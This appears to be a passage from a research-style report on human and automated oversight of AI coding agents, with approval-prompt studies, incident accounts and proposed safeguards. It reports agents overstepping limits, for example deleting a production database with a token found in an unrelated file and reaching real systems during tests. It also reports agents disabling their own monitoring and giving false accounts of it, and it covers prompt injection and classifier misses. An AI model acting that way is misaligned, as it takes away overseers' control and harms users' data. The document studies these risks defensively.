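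Planting only one danger per session was sensible, because a second could have alerted the testers. But it means the 13.6% is an average across testers who were each observed once. Every tester may have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing the danger, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, a company could get much better oversight by choosing its reviewers carefully.

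Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, or how often the check would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. A detection rate means little without this false alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. The company had earlier reported that, in real usage, its check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If the check's false alarm rate in the experiment was anywhere near that low, it was clearly better than the testers at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

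### Independent evidence

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results in the announcement that made the automated check the default for most subscribers. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but none appears to have been published. Still, the difference is so large that a modest bias in the design could not reverse it.

Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted in a post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was less convinced by Anthropic's separate claim to have stopped nearly all prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and asked for more independent confirmation.

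The 89% may also be too optimistic for less obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of the check, used tasks in which the user's intention was clear but the scope or risk of the action was ambiguous. The check missed far more than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor file edits. The test did not include people, who might also do badly on such tasks.

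Human approvers did much better in the most comparable independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required.

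Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. These approvals counted as misses, but most were hardly mistakes, since many people would welcome the call. Excluding that action, participants refused about 68% of the overreaching actions.

Several differences could explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they reviewed were overreach, while Anthropic's testers faced a single danger in a whole session. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Participants had no other work to do, and they spent about eight seconds on each action. Because these conditions all differed at once, the comparison can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that the 13.6% is a result for one kind of prompt and work, not a fixed limit on human attention.

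Yan's experiment gives less reason to think that simply asking fewer questions helps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each prompt wears down the person who answers it, so a system that sends five prompts a day may be safer than one that sends five hundred. Yan gave a second group only ten prompts by letting a model approve eight harmless actions. Participants in this group still saw all seven cases of overreach and refused 53.9% of them, no more than the group with 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts are too few to test fatigue after hundreds, but removing nearly half of the 18 did not make people noticeably more careful.

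From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This difference agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

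### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) described how people supervised Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

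Anthropic thinks users change their oversight strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

This interpretation is plausible, but Anthropic itself mentions others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked. And people who reach 750 sessions are self-selected and may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

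Most of the interruptions were also about getting the work done. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists was to stop a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

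A user who watches the agent instead of approving its actions has a job closer to the safety driver's. The agent no longer waits for approval, the person has to notice problems without a prompt, and a deletion may finish within a second. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring may be too strict, but few people with other work will watch a screen for that long.

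### A sensible change or complacency

Developers who give up manual approval may be making a sensible choice, because approval seems to achieve little. If users catch one dangerous command in seven, giving it up raises the number that get through by only about 16%. The time saved could go to forms of supervision that work better. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four such forms: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so they may not be typical.

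Salerno and colleagues also found that survey respondents focused their attention where it mattered. Of the respondents, 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% did the same for unexpected requests. About half set limits on the agent in advance, 69.2% interrupted or redirected it while it worked, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. This is reasonable for many mistakes, because a programmer can run the finished code to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version if it doesn't.

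The same survey contains evidence of complacency. A third of respondents (33.6%) had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Although 69.2% said they intervened while the agent worked, 40.2% reported letting it run with little active monitoring. Some interviewees described gradually losing interest rather than changing their method. One had worried about permissions at first but said that as similar requests kept coming, "I stopped caring." Another, three hours from a deadline, expected to ship the code unread if it passed a test.

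These are self-reports, and people probably overestimate their own care. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, although careful readers may still fail to recognise a dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because users may be approving out of fatigue or time pressure.

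Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give their agents more autonomy compensate by using more safeguards or by reviewing the remaining requests more closely, as would be expected if the change of strategy were sensible. For 48 of 77 combinations of development activity and type of action, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards showed a significant relationship.

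Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This weakens the argument that developers don't need to read approval prompts closely because they inspect the code afterward. A command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

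Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved actions less carefully than others for six of the seven types of action. These are correlations in a volunteer sample that was cut from 583 responses to 203, mostly to remove people who had answered too fast. The researchers also didn't test whether developers who granted more autonomy compensated by watching their agents more closely as they worked, a pattern that Anthropic's usage data suggest.

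The evidence supports the favourable interpretation best for ordinary mistakes. Developers care whether the agent has understood the task, interrupt it when it hasn't, and can usually repair the result. For rare destructive actions, the evidence suggests complacency, because people who stop approving each action don't seem to replace that check with anything that would catch a destructive one. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions through its public interface for developers were irreversible, but that is still around 8,000 in its sample of about a million.

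## Safeguards switched off around AI agents

Users who approve commands too readily at least see them first, but many users let the agent run commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a standing rule allowing this for some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, such as one that deletes a file. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. At some point, 62% of users had either worked with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

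### Standing permission

Most of these rules are broader than they look. About 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which runs other programs, so a rule for `python` covers any script, including one the agent has just written. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. If both percentages are shares of all users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of these two kinds.

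A programmer might add the Python rule only to stop prompts about running a project's tests. The rule stays in place after the tests are finished, much as German workers who bypassed machine guards for one job left them off for the next. A missing guard is visible, but the programmer may not realise that the rule also covers deleting files. Anthropic's automated approval check ignores the broadest rules while it runs but leaves them in the user's settings, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

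The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic made the automated check the default for most subscribers in August, so the figures may have changed since then.

Starting a session with the checks off isn't necessarily reckless. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' decisions about permissions depend partly on where the agent is running. There is little to protect on a disposable machine with no valuable files. Anthropic's figures don't separate sessions on such machines from sessions on a work laptop.

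People who turn off permission prompts probably have a motive closer to the FAA's at Guam than to the factory workers'. Most permission prompts are false alarms, whereas a machine guard obstructs the work itself. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted the automated check because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. This account is a customer story in a product announcement, but it is consistent with how people responded to other alarms that were usually wrong.

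### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* takes its title from "YOLO mode", users' name for letting an agent do anything without asking. The paper covers 290 public reports about 13 products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw not shown to cause damage. It excludes cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

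Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports involving both. The researchers explain that users accepted the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Gusto's engineers might have given a similar explanation.

Automatic approval was seldom the only cause. The model's mistakes contributed to the failures in 168 reports, and faults in the software around the model contributed in 218. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off the protection would have done little harm if the agent had deleted only the duplicates.

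Other users disabled a safeguard because it blocked legitimate work, as many machine guards in factories do. A sandbox restricts which files a command can reach, but it can also stop a program's tests from running. Some products offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox. According to the researchers, repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox permanently. Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 reports.

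The study is much better evidence of how the damage happens than of how often it happens, so its reports are a poor basis for estimating how dangerous automatic approval is. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reported incidents, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start with the checks off. In the formula for bypassed machine guards, those figures give a relative risk of about 1.1, which would mean the prompts made almost no difference. But the two percentages come from different products and periods, and some of the reports involved no harm. The formula also assumes equal use, while an agent that never stops to ask for approval may get through far more work in a session.

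It also shows that programmers can't always repair an agent's mistakes. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack were unrecoverable. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly restored.

### Controls that were missing

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file.

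Railway already had a safeguard against this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately and without asking for confirmation. Like the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, the two routes show the value of a safeguard, because the same mistake could be undone only on the route that had one.

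The other weak point was the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses without knowing that it could also delete data. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, Crane gave away much more access than intended, as the programmer with the Python rule does.

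Crane had relied on written instructions telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He later called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and the same was true of Uber's posters about phones. Neither account mentions a permission prompt. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but text a model generates after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

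PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Within days, it had also extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

Amazon's case is harder to judge because the company disputes the press accounts. In December 2025, an outage hit a service that its cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported that engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and had not needed the second person's approval normally required for changes. Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, the newspaper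 put the outage at 13 hours, and an Amazon spokesperson said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action.

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set up the engineer's access wrongly, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It called the event extremely limited. Both accounts agree that the access was too broad, and Amazon later required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Uber also lost a check, though by choice, when it took the second person out of its cars.

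Excessive access predates AI, as Amazon says. An engineer with too much access usually does no harm because they have no reason to use it, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try whatever it finds, such as Crane's token, which did no harm in its file until an agent came across it.

### A test without walls

Switching off a safeguard can also be a sound decision if another control is working. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of whether its models could break into computers in a simulated network. To measure what the models themselves could do, the company ran them without its usual protections against misuse. It wrote that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

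Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines had live internet access. The models had been told they had none. In three incidents, models got into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident from Irregular's tests.

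Isolation from the internet was meant to be what process industries call the compensating measure for a bypass. The isolation was not actually in place, and nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Nobody was monitoring the logs in real time either. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

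Anthropic says the protections on its released models would have blocked what happened. Uber's car in Tempe at least had a person behind the wheel, though an inattentive one. In Anthropic's cases, the last defence was the model's own judgment, which was unreliable. One model identified a target as real and carried on, while another stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic notes that the model that stopped was its newest, but cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases.

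### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

In all these cases, people had removed the safeguard, left it out or failed to check it. In two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, the agent itself disabled or weakened the monitoring meant to catch its misbehaviour. Both agents were doing routine coding work inside the company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place.

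OpenAI has seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet and does not know whether the models were overzealous or tend to avoid monitoring.

Unlike a car, a coding agent can disable its own monitor, because the monitor is also software and changing software is the agent's job. In Tempe, Volvo's City Safety switched off automatically because engineers had arranged it, and the safety driver was there partly to compensate. When an agent disables a monitor, nobody has decided that the risk is acceptable or appointed a replacement.

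This also undermines the usual way of adding up layers of protection, which assumes that they fail independently. Suppose that an agent does something harmful in one task in 1,000 and that a monitor catches 95% of those cases. Out of 100,000 tasks, five harmful ones get through. Now suppose that the agent also disables the monitor in one task in 2,000:

| When the agent disables the monitor | Harmful tasks that get through, per 100,000 |
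|---|---|
| Never | 5 |
| At random | about 5 |
| Only during harmful tasks | more than 50 |

The agent disables the monitor equally often in the last two rows, but in the last row the monitor is off for half of the harmful tasks. The real risk therefore depends on a question OpenAI hasn't answered, which is whether its agents are merely overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. If they are merely overzealous, the risk may be near the middle row, but a tendency to evade monitoring would push it towards the bottom row. Overzealousness isn't entirely reassuring either, because an agent that stretches one instruction may stretch another in the same task.

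People may also take a long time to notice that an agent has removed a monitor, because a working monitor raises no alerts either when all is well. Asking the agent may not help, since its answer may be wrong. In the file-damage study, among cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. A false account misleads the user, though it doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive.

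People still contributed to OpenAI's two cases by giving the agents enough access to change the monitoring. Such access is hard to limit. In 77 of the 290 file-damage reports, a restriction on an agent's built-in tools did not cover shell commands, so the agent could use those commands to reach the same files. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for its models to disable.

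## Ways to make oversight hold

Anthropic's automated approval check has a rule against what the two OpenAI agents did. By default, it blocks an agent from turning off logging or editing its own permission settings. The protection this gives depends on how often the check recognises a dangerous action, and Anthropic has published figures on that. Other remedies leave the decision to a person but involve asking fewer or better questions, testing whether the person is still reading, or limiting the damage from a wrong answer.

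### How the automated check decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the classifier, the AI model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

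Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions allowed (misses) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks allowed (misses) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

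Uber also accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms when it suppressed hard braking. But Anthropic measured both error rates, and a command can wait while the second stage evaluates it, whereas Uber's car kept moving.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is therefore worth having if a missed danger does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent is told why its action was refused and tries another way. Losing a database does far more harm than 780 retries, so on a live system the first stage alone might seem the better choice.

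People would probably not put up with a false alarm rate of 8.5%. Claude Code hands the decision back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 235 actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

The 17% comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

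The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. This stops the agent, or an attacker who has planted text in a file, from arguing for a bad action. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up.

The exemption for file edits is a larger gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, agents that could not find the usual command for deleting stored data instead edited the file that listed the data, and the check never examined those edits. The check also allowed most of the unsafe commands it did examine. The test used deliberately vague requests, so its error rates don't carry over to ordinary work, but agents will make unchecked file edits there too.

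After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

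### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for severity, and also for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. Sessions with the automated check had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

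Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them contain serious harm, and the safety system flags all 63. If it also flags 937 other sessions under manual approval, the rate for that mode is 6.3%. If it flags 2,562 other sessions under the automated check, the rate is 2.4%. The automated check would then look more than twice as safe as manual approval, even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

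Something like this could happen if agents that run without interruption do more things that look suspicious, or if the check's refusals make a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The flagging system may also miss the same kinds of harm as the check. That harm would then be absent from the 2.4%, while the 6.3% would include many of the dangers that a distracted person lets through.

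The bias could also run the other way, because longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm. A comparison per action might therefore favour the check even more. Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm in all their sessions would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until someone does that, the experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence for the check than the production data.

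### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* turns its argument that prompts wear down the reviewer into a simulation, in which asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some actions. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold *θ* and sends the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of prompts so far:

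*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts for which the reviewer catches everything. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20% at the 65th prompt.

Danger can get through because the program allowed it or because the tired reviewer did:

dangerous actions that get through = dangerous actions scored below *θ* + sum of [1 − *r*(*ℓ*)] over the dangerous actions sent to the reviewer

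Lowering the threshold reduces the first term but increases the second. Take 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25. Suppose that the ten riskiest-looking actions include four of the dangerous ones and the 40 riskiest-looking include eight, spread evenly among the prompts:

| Prompts | Allowed by the program | Missed by the reviewer | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
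| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Asking about everything is worse here than asking about 40 actions, though still better than asking about ten.

The simulation itself used 125 actions, mostly hard cases, and tried three capacities:

| Capacity | Share of actions escalated at the best setting | Danger that gets through at the best setting | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
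|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the best settings sent most actions to the reviewer, because about two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need review. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the best settings should send a much smaller share.

Only part of this was measured. The risk scores came from fixed rules and a real AI model, and the author labelled the actions by hand. No human reviewers took part, and the author assumed a fatigue curve in which a reviewer starts out perfect and tires. The author acknowledges that the harm from too many prompts follows from this assumption.

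Existing experiments on people only partly fit the curve. In Yan's experiment, cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make participants more careful. The equation predicts this if their capacity was above 18. The results from Anthropic's testers are harder to reconcile with the curve, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start. With a similar reviewer, who catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, 8.6 of the ten dangerous actions in the example get through with 40 prompts and 8.9 with 100. Asking that reviewer less often saves them time but hardly improves safety.

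Limiting workload still makes sense for reviewers who start out careful. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum review load per person and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. The capacities in the simulation are invented, so an organisation would have to measure its own reviewers to set the limit.

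### Better questions

Reviewers may do better when they are asked easier questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agent platforms moving beyond a choice between approving and refusing. People can review a plan before the agent starts, change the details of a proposed action, or see a special warning when an action is irreversible. Salerno and colleagues likewise suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

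Reviewing a whole plan replaces many small approval requests with one that people seem more willing to refuse, judging by how often Claude Code users reject plans. However, the agent may not follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to the agent's actions. Plan review is good at catching a misunderstood task, but it can't catch a destructive command that the plan doesn't mention.

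Even an accurate permission prompt about a single action can hide the danger. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless they know what the file contains.

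One proposal is an approval screen that tells the reviewer what an action would do. For example, when an agent asks to send an attachment, the screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states in one sentence that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice data. The reviewer can open the recorded events that support that sentence. A separate program tracks where each file's contents came from, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's account.

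Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 volunteers. Each person made 12 decisions with one version, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe:

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, user's restriction and full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
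| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last two screens contain the same information, so they differ only in how it is organised. After statistical adjustment, organising it gave a 7.9-percentage-point improvement, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The consequence screen also gave no advantage when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either screen.

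Better screens also made people refuse more legitimate work. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and these rates still held, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would lead to about 190 extra refusals of harmless actions for each additional dangerous action caught. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people are more on guard when half the requests are unsafe. At 33 seconds per prompt, a reviewer would spend 55 minutes on 100 prompts, so this kind of screen suits systems that rarely prompt the reviewer.

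People could come to trust the sentence describing the consequence too much. Hossain and colleagues didn't test what happens when it is wrong, and they call for a study that does. They did test the tracking program as an automatic gate with no person involved. Out of 120 attacks on each of two AI agents, the number that succeeded fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The drop in successful attacks was a bigger effect than any of the screens had on people, although the attacks were scripted and the program had a complete record of events, which real systems may not provide.

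### Supporting the reviewer

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed many measures to help people who oversee agents. The measures come from other fields, and some have a better record than others. The paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents.

Several proposals deliberately add steps to the review. Reviewers might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Recording a view first is meant to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer, but it did not protect the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

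Breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts address fatigue. On Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break fully restored performance. But for people like Anthropic's testers, a break could at best raise detection from 5% back to the initial 17%.

Changing who reviews the output might matter more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not benefit from approving the output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer who bears little of the loss from a missed danger but all of the delay from checking has a reason to approve the output without checking it.

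Employers can also monitor the reviewers. Warning signs include reviewers disagreeing with the agent less often, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to rate employees. They also expect people to adapt to whatever the employer measures. Tesla drivers, for example, learned to nudge the wheel, and a reviewer whose employer measures review time can wait before clicking.

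Evidence that adding a second reviewer helps is mixed. Some experiments on searching for rare targets found that a second person reduces the misses caused by rarity, while others found no such effect. Two inattentive reviewers can also miss most dangerous commands even when they work independently: if each misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, both will miss about three-quarters. Uber made better use of a second person when it returned to two people per car, because one of them had only to watch the road and take over when needed.

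### Planted tests

Airports have tested their baggage screeners on the job for years. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, the X-ray machine adds pictures of weapons or bombs to images of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and learn immediately whether they caught each one, and the results provide a record of their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

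Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed 250 real displays with 50 test displays that all contained a T, and afterwards showed the students where it was. The students then found more of the real Ts, without raising more false alarms.

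In a later experiment with 32 students and two target letters, planted tests raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. This useful gain removed about a quarter of the misses, but the students still missed 24.4% of the targets. Eye tracking showed that they looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter used in most of the tests, but didn't search more of the display.

The method's main weakness is that it may help people find only the kind of target that is planted. When all of the planted targets were one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that plants only fake deletion commands may end up with reviewers who learn to notice deletions but still approve commands that leak passwords. The targets were also simple letters, and they appeared in one real display in ten, which is more often than most dangers occur.

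Planted tests are more convincing as a way to measure oversight. It takes about 150 dangers to show that a monitor misses fewer than 2% of them. That many could take years to occur naturally, but a developer could plant them much faster. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time, to tell whether they miss problems because they are overloaded or because they lack knowledge.

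The tests also use up reviewers' attention. At Becker and colleagues' rate, one prompt in six would be fake, and under the fatigue equation every fake prompt brings the reviewer closer to the limit. A few tests a week would be enough to measure a team's performance, but perhaps not to keep any one reviewer alert.

### Limiting the damage

Other controls, such as a sandbox, limit the harm when someone eventually approves the wrong thing. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. People switch off safeguards that are this inconvenient, so a sandbox works best for tasks that rarely need anything outside it.

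A system can also make actions reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions for 48 hours. *Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a tool that combines reversibility with an automated check. Caper saves a copy of the working environment, runs the proposed command in isolation and records which files changed and what the command tried to send. An AI model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

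One of the tests hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, so nothing in the command looked suspicious. Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool:

| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | |
| Claude Code's automated check | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's AI model without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
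| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the record, Caper's AI model could avoid harm only by blocking most of the safe tasks too. With the record, it made fewer errors of both kinds, as signal detection theory predicts when a detector gets better evidence. On a broader set of tasks the gap was smaller, with 6.7% harmful outcomes for Caper and 14.8% for Claude Code's check. That check used another company's AI model as the classifier, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it.

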